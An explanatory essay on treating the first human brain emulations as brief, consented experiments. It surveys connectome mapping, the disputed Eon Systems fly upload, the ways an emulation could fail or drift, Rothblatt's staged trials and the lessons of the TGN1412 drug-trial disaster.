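# Running the first human brain emulations as brief, consented experiments

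## What an early emulation is and what has been proposed

A brain emulation, often called an upload, is a computer model that copies the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the first attempts may work badly or break down soon after they start. One proposed response is to treat the first human emulations as short experiments. Researchers would scan the brain of a volunteer, the donor, start an emulation from the scan, run it for a short preset time, then stop it and study the result. Later runs would last longer only if earlier ones gave good evidence that they could. The donor would agree to all of this before the scan.

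With current methods, the donor does not survive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes mapping a brain's wiring as inherently destructive, because technicians fix the dead brain chemically and slice it up. The emulation starts from the stored data, called a snapshot. The snapshot remains after a run ends, so researchers could start the emulation again from the same moment, or run several copies (instances) side by side. Drug trials can't do this, because a patient can't be returned to their exact state before the first dose. A run can end in a pause, which saves the emulation's latest state so that it can resume, or in deletion, which doesn't save that state.

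An emulation's run may be short for three reasons. The model may fail, so that its activity collapses or its behaviour drifts away from anything the donor would have done. The experimenters may stop a working emulation at a planned time. Or the money or hardware may run out, forcing an unplanned shutdown. Only the planned ending is part of the proposal. Better neuroscience might prevent a failure, and a reserve fund might prevent a shutdown for lack of money, but a planned ending needs a justification because it stops an emulation that could have continued.

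Five works discuss how first runs ought to go. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and biotechnology entrepreneur, argued in 2011 for staged trials. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) discusses what experimenters may owe to emulated animals and, later, to emulated people. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) considers the choice of the first volunteer. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski wrote in 2022 about how vulnerable emulations would be to whoever runs them, and about institutions that might protect them. The most recent work is by Linssen and Koene (2025); Randal Koene is a neuroscientist who has long worked on brain emulation.

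### How an emulation would be made

The work starts with preserving the brain. Nectome, an American company, combines chemical fixation with low-temperature storage. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that this technique preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains in great detail. The preserved brain does not work, and nobody can restart it.

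Technicians then cut the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others and through how many synapses (points of contact). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.

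Modellers must assign working properties to the cells and synapses in a wiring map before it can compute anything, and the map is a poor guide to those properties. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, among other things. Modellers with recordings from a living brain can tune these values until the model's activity matches them. For a human donor they would have almost no recordings, since single-cell recording in people happens only in clinical settings and samples tiny volumes. They would have to infer function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. This step probably matters more than any other to whether an early human emulation works.

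The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Light, sound and touch have to reach the right sensory neurons, and motor neuron activity has to become movement or speech, which changes what the emulation senses. Finally, the model has to change as it runs, because a living brain constantly strengthens, weakens and rewires its connections.

### Emulation and imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "simulation" if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an "emulation" if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

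Nobody knows how much internal detail an emulation needs. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a working minimum: a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types, neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals, millisecond timing and a virtual body. A model could have all of these and still be a bad copy. Only testing can establish its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches its donor on stated measurements.

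Some recent projects with similar-sounding names are imitations rather than emulations. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. In December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on a mouse "digital twin" from the start-up Exin in *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*. Over three nights, an AI agent showed a live mouse pictures and played it sounds, predicted its reactions, compared the predictions with the recordings and updated the model. The data come from a single animal, and no peer-reviewed paper supports them. Even if its predictions become very good, a model of this kind reproduces the mouse's responses without copying the wiring that causes them.

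### Where the technology stands

The modern discussion dates from a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole brain emulation* (2008). Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found large gains in recording, mapping and modelling, nearly all in small animals. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution; the best figures are about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in a roundworm. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

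The models themselves look like this, on the descriptions that Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons give:

| Animal | Neurons | What a leading model reproduces | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Crawling, with a simulated body | Most other behaviour; what there is is often inaccurate |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Swimming in response to visual motion | A finished wiring map; most other behaviour |
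| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Activity in the feeding and grooming circuits | Learning, hormones, courtship, flight |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Firing patterns in a patch of visual cortex (52,000 neurons) | The rest of the brain, measured wiring, a body |
| Human | about 86 billion | Activity in the right number of very simple neurons | Any cell-by-cell wiring |

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 human brain simulation in which researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of the speed of a brain, which works out to ten hours of running time. At that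 speed, an emulation would need four months to get through one day of subjective time, the time that passes for the emulation itself. Hardware limits alone could therefore keep the first runs short, even if longer ones were planned.

The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human emulation probably in a few decades.

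### The fly that Eon Systems announced

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, claims to have got much further. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, stops to clean its antennae, finds food and eats it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that a post about the first "multi-behaviour" brain upload appeared on 7 March, a post that said Eon had uploaded a fruit fly on 8 March, and a technical explanation on 10 March.

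Eon Systems' explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the headlines. Eon combined existing models. The main brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge, fires when it reaches a threshold and resets. All neurons have the same settings, and Mineault notes that the strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. The model still has predictive value. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, experimenters activated the neurons it had identified in tests on living flies, and some of its predictions held while others did not.

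The problem is the link between the brain and the body. A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few of them and turns it into instructions such as "forward" or "left". Controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly then move the legs. Eon Systems also concedes that the visual activity on screen is somewhat "decorative", and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

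Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, nevertheless called the result "a real uploaded animal" in a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to say so without very good evidence. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the most damaging criticism, which is that the body model can already walk, groom and feed, so a script of three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Eon did not simulate any of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, that turn commands into leg movements in a real fly.

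Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington then ran something close to a control experiment. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that they connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and that the fly walked. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, told the magazine that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

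*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also reports Andregg's reply that uploading comes in levels. That may be how the field will progress, but it does not make the claim true. A model without learning, hunger or a nerve cord cannot behave as that fly would have behaved, so it is not an emulation in the ordinary sense. Similarly, if engineers fill the gaps in an early human emulation with trained components for speech, a fluent conversation will be very weak evidence that the brain model works well.

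Researchers have now mapped one of the missing parts. A connectome of around 160,000 neurons that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord appeared in June 2026, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the connectome of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest to date. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Hobbyists soon used the data to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded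 that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome.

Eon next aims to emulate a mouse brain, within two years of the fly, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very optimistic. Schons, who is hopeful about the field, thinks recent advances could reduce the time and cost of mapping the mouse brain's wiring alone to about five years and $100 million.

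### Whether anyone would be there

Andregg said of the fly that nobody knows what its experience is and that Eon takes the possibility seriously; Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The question matters much more for a human emulation. Caring for the emulation, and setting stopping rules (conditions fixed in advance on which a run must halt) to protect it, make sense only if a good enough emulation might be conscious, so that a run could go well or badly for it. The usual reason for thinking it might be is functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do to one another and not on what they are made of. Schons accepts that an exceptionally accurate model could in theory include consciousness. The main objection is that computing a process is different from undergoing it. The philosopher John Searle made famous the comparison with a simulated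 storm, which leaves the computer dry. A simulated brain might likewise lack whatever in living tissue produces experience. No test can settle this at present. The proposal requires only that an emulation might be conscious, since a real chance of hurting someone is reason enough for precautions. Someone certain that Searle was right would have no obligations to the emulation, though the donor would still have died in the scan.

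## Why the first emulations could fail or deteriorate

An early emulation could fail within a second of starting, or it could seem healthy for weeks and then deteriorate. A ten-minute run can only reveal faults that appear within ten minutes. Neuroscientists understand the fast faults fairly well because they encounter them whenever they simulate a large network. There is almost no direct evidence about the slow faults, and the case for expecting them rests mainly on what biologists know about living brains.

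These periods are all in subjective time. On a computer as slow as the one at Fudan, a fault that takes a subjective week to develop would not appear for more than two years of real time.

### Runaway firing and silence

The quickest failures come from errors in the wiring map and in the strengths of the synapses. The map will certainly contain mistakes. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which human checkers found signs of missing synapses. The strengths are probably a bigger problem, because modellers have to infer them from structure. If the excitatory synapses (those that make the next neuron more likely to fire) are too strong overall, each burst of firing sets off a larger one, and activity can spread until most neurons fire as fast as they can, much as in an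 epileptic seizure. If they are too weak, firing dies out.

A toy calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a network's activity is multiplied by g every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times a second. With g = 1.01, activity reaches about 2.7 times its starting level after one second and about 21,000 times after ten. With g = 0.99, about 37 percent of the activity remains after one second and about 0.004 percent after ten.

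Activity in a real network would not grow 21,000-fold. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after it fires, which limits its firing rate and therefore caps runaway activity. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, also become more active as excitation rises and bring it back down. Homeostasis keeps neurons' activity within bounds more slowly, over hours and days, as neurons weaken their incoming synapses after firing too much and strengthen them after firing too little.

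These brakes would stabilise many networks that fail in the toy model. A difference of 2 percent can still matter, because the brakes hold activity at the right level only if their strength matches the excitation. Suppose inhibition lowers g as activity rises, so that g = 1.01 − 0.01a, where a is activity as a multiple of its healthy level. Activity then holds steady at a = 1, where g is exactly 1. If the modellers overestimate excitation slightly, so that g = 1.03 − 0.01a, activity settles at three times the healthy level. If they underestimate it by the same amount, g = 0.99 − 0.01a, which is below 1 at every level of activity, and the network goes silent. These numbers are only illustrative. Inhibition in a real cortex is much stronger, which makes real networks less sensitive to such errors, but modellers would have to infer its strength from the same scan, with the same uncertainty.

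### Errors that the computer adds

An accurate model can still go wrong because of the way a computer runs it. A living neuron can fire at any instant, but a simulation advances in time steps. The simplest programs treat every spike (the brief pulse a neuron sends when it fires) as if it came at the end of a step, so two neurons that should fire a hundredth of a millisecond apart fire together. Their spikes then arrive together, which makes the neurons receiving them more likely to fire together too, and false synchrony can build up across the network. Real brains show strong synchrony in deep sleep and in seizures, so an experimenter could mistake this error for the emulated brain's own activity.

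Linssen and Koene warn that too coarse a time step produces this effect, which gradually disappears as the step shrinks. They draw on *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times* (2010), by Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues, which proposed a solution that needs less computation than very small steps. Each spike carries an extra number recording when within the step it occurred, so the program can keep a longer step and still deliver spikes at the right moment. The method is nearly exact, according to *Questions and answers about precise neurons*, a guide for users of NEST, a standard program for simulating networks of neurons. In a network of about 10,000 neurons that each fire around ten times a second, it misses at most five spikes a second, or one in 20,000.

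NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* lets readers repeat an experiment that Hansel and colleagues reported in 1998. The program simulates 128 neurons, all connected to one another, for ten seconds, once with exact spike times and once with spikes tied to steps of 1/32 of a millisecond. It measures synchrony by dividing the variance of the network's average voltage by the average variance of the individual neurons' voltages. This ratio is close to zero when the neurons fluctuate independently, because their fluctuations cancel in the average, and rises to 1 when they all move together. Hansel and colleagues found that tying spikes to the steps distorts this measure considerably.

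An emulation's timing errors may not show in any single cell. In a test on 225 neurons, *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* reports that small timing errors left the long-run statistics of individual cells unchanged but could severely affect whether the whole network fired at once. Detailed neuron models also need finer time steps than simple ones. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* reports that a model neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, behaved wrongly at steps of 0.05 milliseconds, and used steps of 0.005 milliseconds instead. Linssen and Koene note that halving the step typically doubles the computing, so the finer step needs about ten times as much computing.

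Still, false synchrony is probably the least worrying of the fast failures. *EvtSNN* describes small mismatches between two simulators that fade as the neurons' voltages decay, though a time step of one millisecond did change the firing pattern. Adding random noise to the model removes the artificial synchrony, according to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks* (2011). Engineers can also check for false synchrony by repeating a simulation with a smaller time step, while no equally simple check exists for a wrong synaptic strength.

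### How long large simulations have run

The biggest models offer little evidence about stability. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice the Fudan model's 47.8 trillion, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its main results concern computing performance, such as how efficiently the program uses 11.2 million processor cores. The wiring comes from MRI scans, as it did at Fudan. To save memory, the program can recompute synapses when needed instead of storing them. A synapse recomputed from a formula seems unable to retain changes from learning, so engineers would have to give up this method, or modify it heavily, to emulate a particular person.

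A smaller model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex is more informative. It has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in 32 areas, according to *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* reports that the model matched recordings from real monkeys when it was in a metastable regime, where activity holds a pattern for a while and then shifts. Activity spread stably between areas when the long-range synapses were moderately strong onto excitatory neurons and stronger onto inhibitory ones. This is the same balance as in the toy example, but in a network with realistic structure. The model is still far from a self-contained brain, because it includes only one square millimetre of each area, gives every neuron the same electrical properties, and replaces the rest of the brain with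 a constant supply of random spikes.

The wiring data do not determine the right balance, so modellers have to search for it. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that even the best available data on connections leave a realistic network underconstrained, so modellers must explore the range of values that the data allow. They add that simulations alone often fail to reveal why the activity is stable. A team could therefore tune an emulation until its activity looked healthy and still not know what kept it healthy, or whether the settings it found were the donor's.

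Mathematical analysis can help with this, but it can also contain errors. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews models that describe whole populations of neurons by a few averages. It derives the equations again and shows that the original equation for fluctuations omitted a term as large as the ones it kept. Destexhe and one other person had first derived that equation, and two later models reused it. The correction changes the conditions under which the theory predicts stable fluctuations, but not the form of the equation for average activity.

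Bossard and colleagues also report that a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, takes about 200 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) to simulate ten seconds of activity. They report that a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes. At that rate, simulating one day would take more than two years. The Fudan model covered about five minutes, so evidence from these large simulations extends to minutes at most.

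The small-animal models add little evidence about whether a human emulation would remain stable. Schons mentions that most of the virtual brain in the 2024 fly model was silenced so that it would not interfere with feeding. A mostly silent network is unlikely to develop runaway activity, so its stability is weak evidence about how a fully active one would behave.

### Missing chemistry and missing sleep

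An emulation that works for its first minute may still lack things a brain needs to keep working for a day. Neurons respond to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how large groups of cells behave. They also depend on hormones from the body and on glia, the non-neuronal cells that clear away used neurotransmitter and help supply energy. Schons leaves hormones and glia out of his guide. He also writes that no existing brain model has all the components he thinks an emulation needs.

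If an emulation's chemistry is wrong, its activity could remain orderly and stable, yet it might never wake up. Bossard and colleagues discuss a whole-brain model by Sacha and colleagues in which the speed of certain synapses, and the tendency of neurons to fire less after sustained activity, determine whether the brain's rhythms resemble wakefulness, anaesthesia or deep sleep. The model illustrates how this failure could happen, but it simulates brain regions rather than individual neurons, so it can't be used to predict what a particular emulation would do.

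Smaller errors could leave an emulation awake but impaired. Linssen and Koene point to COMT, a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. If an ordinary genetic difference in one enzyme can affect thinking, a model that treats dopamine crudely could plausibly produce someone who thinks noticeably worse than the donor did.

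An emulation's need for sleep is harder to predict. People who go a night or two without sleep become forgetful and confused, and sleep helps the brain store the previous day's memories. If a model copies the processes that make a brain tired but omits those that restore it, the emulation should get worse hour by hour. If the model omits both, the emulation might never tire, but it might also fail to store new memories properly. Ten-minute simulations are too short to show which would happen.

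Leaving out some of the biology would help. Linssen and Koene give limited blood oxygen as an example of a feature of real brains that modellers may not want to copy, and an emulation without blood vessels cannot have a stroke. But nobody has a reliable list of which parts of the biology are dispensable, and the effects of omitting a part may go unnoticed unless someone tests for them specifically.

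### Changes to memory and personality

Some memory damage would be present from the start but noticed only later. If synapses store memories, a scan that misses some synapses could erase or distort those memories. Linssen and Koene compare the result to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. An emulation missing a year of memories might talk normally for days before someone asked about that year. Drift, by contrast, is a gradual change in the emulation caused by faults in the model, mostly in the rules by which the emulation learns.

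Many learning rules strengthen a synapse when the neuron before it fires just before the neuron after it. The stronger synapse makes the second neuron more likely to fire right after the first, which strengthens the synapse again. In living brains, homeostasis limits this feedback. Without it, strong synapses would keep getting stronger. In a toy calculation, a synapse that a faulty rule strengthens by 1 percent a day would be 2.7 times as strong after 100 days. The emulation might then keep returning to the same memories or habits while others faded. A homeostatic rule with the wrong settings could instead damage memories by evening out the differences in synaptic strength that store them.

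Such rules are also hard to program. The best-known one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse according to the order of the spikes on either side and the interval between them. Linssen, Babu and colleagues (2025), in *NESTML*, call even this rule tricky to implement correctly, especially when the network is spread over many computers, because the program must carefully track spike times and communication delays. They recommend running a model on more than one simulator, since any simulator may contain bugs or unexamined assumptions that only matter in particular circumstances. Some models also save memory by storing numbers in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values for a synapse, so rounding could erase or exaggerate a small learned change.

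A long stable period wouldn't rule these problems out. *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (2022) warns that slow processes in synapses can cause an abrupt change late in a simulation. It also notes that under some learning rules, synaptic strengths take a long time to reach a new equilibrium. In an emulation, a gradual change could therefore go unnoticed until it pushed the network past a threshold. Linssen and Koene mention in passing, while asking who would be liable, that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it.

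### Departing from the donor without failing

Even an emulation that works perfectly will become different from its donor as it has new experiences and learns from them. Its situation alone would also change it. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs and goals to shift when a person no longer has a biological body, so they favour testing an emulation immediately after it starts.

Single spikes diverge much sooner than that. Networks of neurons are often chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. According to NEST's question-and-answer page, two computers running the same network soon produce completely different spike sequences if they round numbers differently, or even if a programmer writes the terms of an equation in another order. Two instances from one snapshot could therefore diverge for reasons unrelated to health. Hardly anyone would count this as a malfunction, since a living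 brain doesn't repeat its spikes exactly either. Bossard and colleagues make the general point that a model can miss the exact path of activity and still reproduce the averages and variability that matter for a given question.

The philosopher Corry Shores gives divergence much more weight in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011). He cites research suggesting that the brain's random fluctuations resemble 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict and each event affects later ones at unpredictable intervals. Suppose someone copies a brain so perfectly that at first neither the original nor the copy can tell which is which. Because both are still subject to wild randomness, Shores concludes that their minds could "veer off wildly"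 from each other, and that the attempt to copy a person might produce an entirely different person.

The first part of this is right, and chaos would lead to the same conclusion even if the noise were tame. The second part needs more than Shores provides. Whatever noise the donor's brain contained, it was there all the donor's life, and most people's characters are nevertheless fairly stable from one year to the next. A faithful copy should inherit whatever keeps them stable. The argument also doesn't show that a diverging copy is malfunctioning. If the donor could have lived on, chance would have taken the donor in one of many possible directions too, and an emulation that ends up in another of them has not thereby gone wrong. (Whether it is still the donor is a separate question, about personal identity.)

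In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, particularly after a destructive scan, which leaves no living donor to compare with. Comparing several instances of the same snapshot could help, because chance should make them change in different directions, whereas a fault in the model should push them all in roughly the same one. But instances in the same unusual surroundings may also learn the same things, so a shared change would not prove that the model is faulty.

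### Whether the brain's resilience would carry over

The best reason for optimism is that brains survive a great deal of damage. Neurons die throughout adult life without obvious effect, and many people recover at least partly from strokes. Shores himself describes patients who still seem to have a unified consciousness even though their hemispheres no longer communicate normally. Brains also cope with noise and may even benefit from it. He cites research in which neurons respond differently each time to the same stimulus, and this variation helps the brain judge how uncertain it should be. So an emulation may not need perfect wiring or synapses.

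A good scan would copy the part of this resilience that lies in the wiring, where many neurons do similar jobs and others can make up for a lost one. The rest comes from living processes. A stroke patient improves over weeks partly because the surviving tissue rewires itself, and homeostasis brings overactive or underactive neurons back into their normal range. An emulation would have these abilities only if modellers built them in. Without them, it would keep the defects it started with and have little defence against new ones.

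Whether errors are random or systematic also matters. Damage in a living brain is often scattered, and scattered errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 equally strong inputs and the modellers get each one wrong by about 10 percent, at random and independently. The total is then wrong by only about 0.3 percent (10 percent divided by the square root of 1,000). But if they misjudge the whole type of synapse by 10 percent, every input is wrong in the same direction and the total is wrong by the full 10 percent. Mistakes in tracing individual fibres may be closer to random, though software can also miss the same sort of synapse repeatedly. Mistakes in the properties of a cell type, a neuromodulator or a learning rule are systematic.

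Living brains cope badly with errors that affect a whole class of cells. A mutation in a single gene for an ion channel (a pore through which a neuron's electrical current flows) can cause severe epilepsy in a brain whose wiring looks normal. The mutation changes the same component in many neurons at once, as a wrong setting for a cell type would in an emulation.

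## The case for a brief run and how one would proceed

Some faults in an early emulation may stay hidden until somebody runs a whole human brain, and the emulation running at that moment may suffer from them. The argument for keeping that run short goes like this:

1. Some faults appear only when a whole human brain runs, so tests on animals or on parts of a brain won't find them all.
2. If a fault causes distress, the harm to the emulation grows with the time it spends in that state.
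3. So the shortest run that yields the needed information is the least harmful way to get it.

Nobody has run an accurate copy of a whole human brain, so the claim about hidden faults is an inference from how brains are built. Every region gets much of its input from other regions, and a partial model has to replace that input. The macaque model, for example, uses random spikes, so it cannot show what would happen if the missing regions overreacted to signals from the visual cortex. Wakefulness and sleep also depend on small groups of cells deep in the brain that influence nearly all the rest of it.

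Brief runs could be the least harmful way to get this information and still do more harm than the information is worth. The argument for them also assumes that stopping an emulation does it no harm. If deletion is a harm, ten short runs that each end in deletion could be worse than one long run.

### Rothblatt's staged trials

Martine Rothblatt's 2011 essay *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the think tank Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, proposes approaching the first conscious run in stages. It concerns "mindclones", software minds built from the recorded data of a person's life. Developers would first build only the ability to reason, including about moral questions, and run many simulations until it matched the original person's reasoning. Next they would add emotions, with settings for pain, pleasure and other feelings, but connect them to a "black box"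 where instruments would register the feelings without anyone having them. Finally, they would add what she calls the identity module, which would hold the person's memories and habits of thought.

Rothblatt thinks there is no one to hurt until a "consciousness bridge" connects the three modules, at which point a sentient research subject would exist. Developers would therefore need approval from an ethics committee before switching the bridge on. They would first ask to connect a small part of each module briefly. If the results were good, they would ask for more, until they had a protocol for waking a mindclone safely and indefinitely, much as doctors have protocols for bringing patients out of induced comas. If the test equipment indicated a serious problem, they would promptly put the mindclone into "sleep-mode". They would also have to end each experiment gracefully or let the mindclone's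 life continue.

The plan depends on a disputed view of suffering. Rothblatt, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that pain is not really suffering unless there is a self to feel it, and she accepts that most animals therefore cannot suffer from pain. Many people would reject that view. If they are right, her second stage could already involve suffering, which instruments would record while everyone in the laboratory believed there was no self to feel it.

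Engineers probably could not divide a scanned brain this way either. Rothblatt's developers write each module separately, so they can decide what to connect. A scan produces a single network, in which the same synapses may store a memory and help process what the person is seeing now. A surgeon could not remove a person's identity and leave their reasoning intact, and an engineer with a wiring map could hardly do better. Engineers could divide a scan by anatomy, for instance into the visual cortex, the cerebellum or one hemisphere, but these pieces do not correspond to Rothblatt's modules. A smaller piece is also not always safer, because half a brain can evidently support a person. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and many of those children go on to talk and attend school.

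Starting the first whole-brain run in a state like anaesthesia or deep sleep may be a better substitute for the bridge. Anaesthetists can switch off consciousness while leaving the brain intact, and modellers can already make a coarse whole-brain model produce the rhythms of either state. A team could look for runaway firing or silence before trying to wake anyone. This would keep the useful part of Rothblatt's plan, which is to test as much as possible before there is a subject. It would not be completely safe, because a faulty model might show the rhythms of deep sleep without being unconscious.

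### What drug trials do about unknown dangers

Rothblatt compares her plan to the first tests of a new drug, in which a healthy volunteer takes a very small dose for a very short time. Some of these trials have failed in ways that are worth knowing in detail.

On 13 March 2006, a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Six healthy young men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who were among the doctors who later treated the men, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Staff infused 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight into each man over three to six minutes, with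 ten minutes between men. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and blood pressure fell at around four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but one spent 21 days in intensive care and had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes.

The sixth man received the drug an hour after the first, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Attarwala writes that the first man already had symptoms by then, which just about fits the timing of the headaches, but one man with a headache would probably not have stopped the trial. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, they would have stopped the trial, and the other five men would have stayed out of intensive care.

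Spacing out the doses would not have helped the first man in the TGN1412 trial. Spacing protects the people who come after him, while his own safety depends on the dose and on how fast the staff react. For an emulation, the equivalent is to run one instance, stop, and study the results before starting another. A team with spare processors might prefer to start a hundred instances at once to get better statistics. That would repeat the TGN1412 mistake, probably in a worse form, because a hundred instances of one snapshot share every fault in the model. The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason for dosing volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements, and all of these would tempt an emulation team too.

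Staff can also respond only to problems they know about. Under the trial's protocol, blood samples went to an outside laboratory, which analysed them eight hours after the infusions, too late to guide the men's early treatment. An emulation team would face the same problem if it needed a day to analyse the recordings from a ten-minute run. Delays matter more when an emulation runs fast. If an operator needs one minute to notice trouble and halt an emulation running at 100 times the speed of a brain, 100 subjective minutes pass. The slow hardware that makes early emulations impractical would also make them safer, because at the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120 of a brain's, only half a subjective second would pass in that minute.

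After the trial, a British expert group recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person and leaving enough time for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now calls for a similar precaution with each new group of volunteers, in which one person takes the drug before the rest, followed by an observation period and a review of the data. Dosing must stop immediately if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions that are not classed as "serious". If such a rule stops researchers from raising the dose, they may not repeat the dose they had reached, though they may try a lower one.

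These rules carry over fairly directly. A team would run a single instance, no faster than a biological brain, for a time fixed in advance. The stopping rule would act automatically, since a person might be too slow. If the rule halted a run, the team could not restart the same snapshot for the same length of time, but would have to repair the model or try a shorter run. Recognising distress is a harder problem, and the stopping rule depends on reliable signs of it.

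### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug volunteer exists before the trial and normally survives it. The precautions in the London trial were meant to return the six men to their lives. An emulation begins to exist when its run starts, and the planned end of the run may be its deletion. If the scan was destructive, the donor is dead too. Stopping early therefore spares the emulation further distress, but it does not return anyone to safety the way stopping a drug trial should.

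A brain emulation also has no obvious equivalent of a small dose. Researchers could give the men in a drug trial a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. But an awake emulation of a whole brain is fully active from the start, and a team can mostly control only how long it runs and what it experiences. Rothblatt wants the first trials to involve a small sliver of consciousness as well as a small sliver of time. A short run is easy to arrange, but nobody knows how to limit an emulation to a sliver of consciousness.

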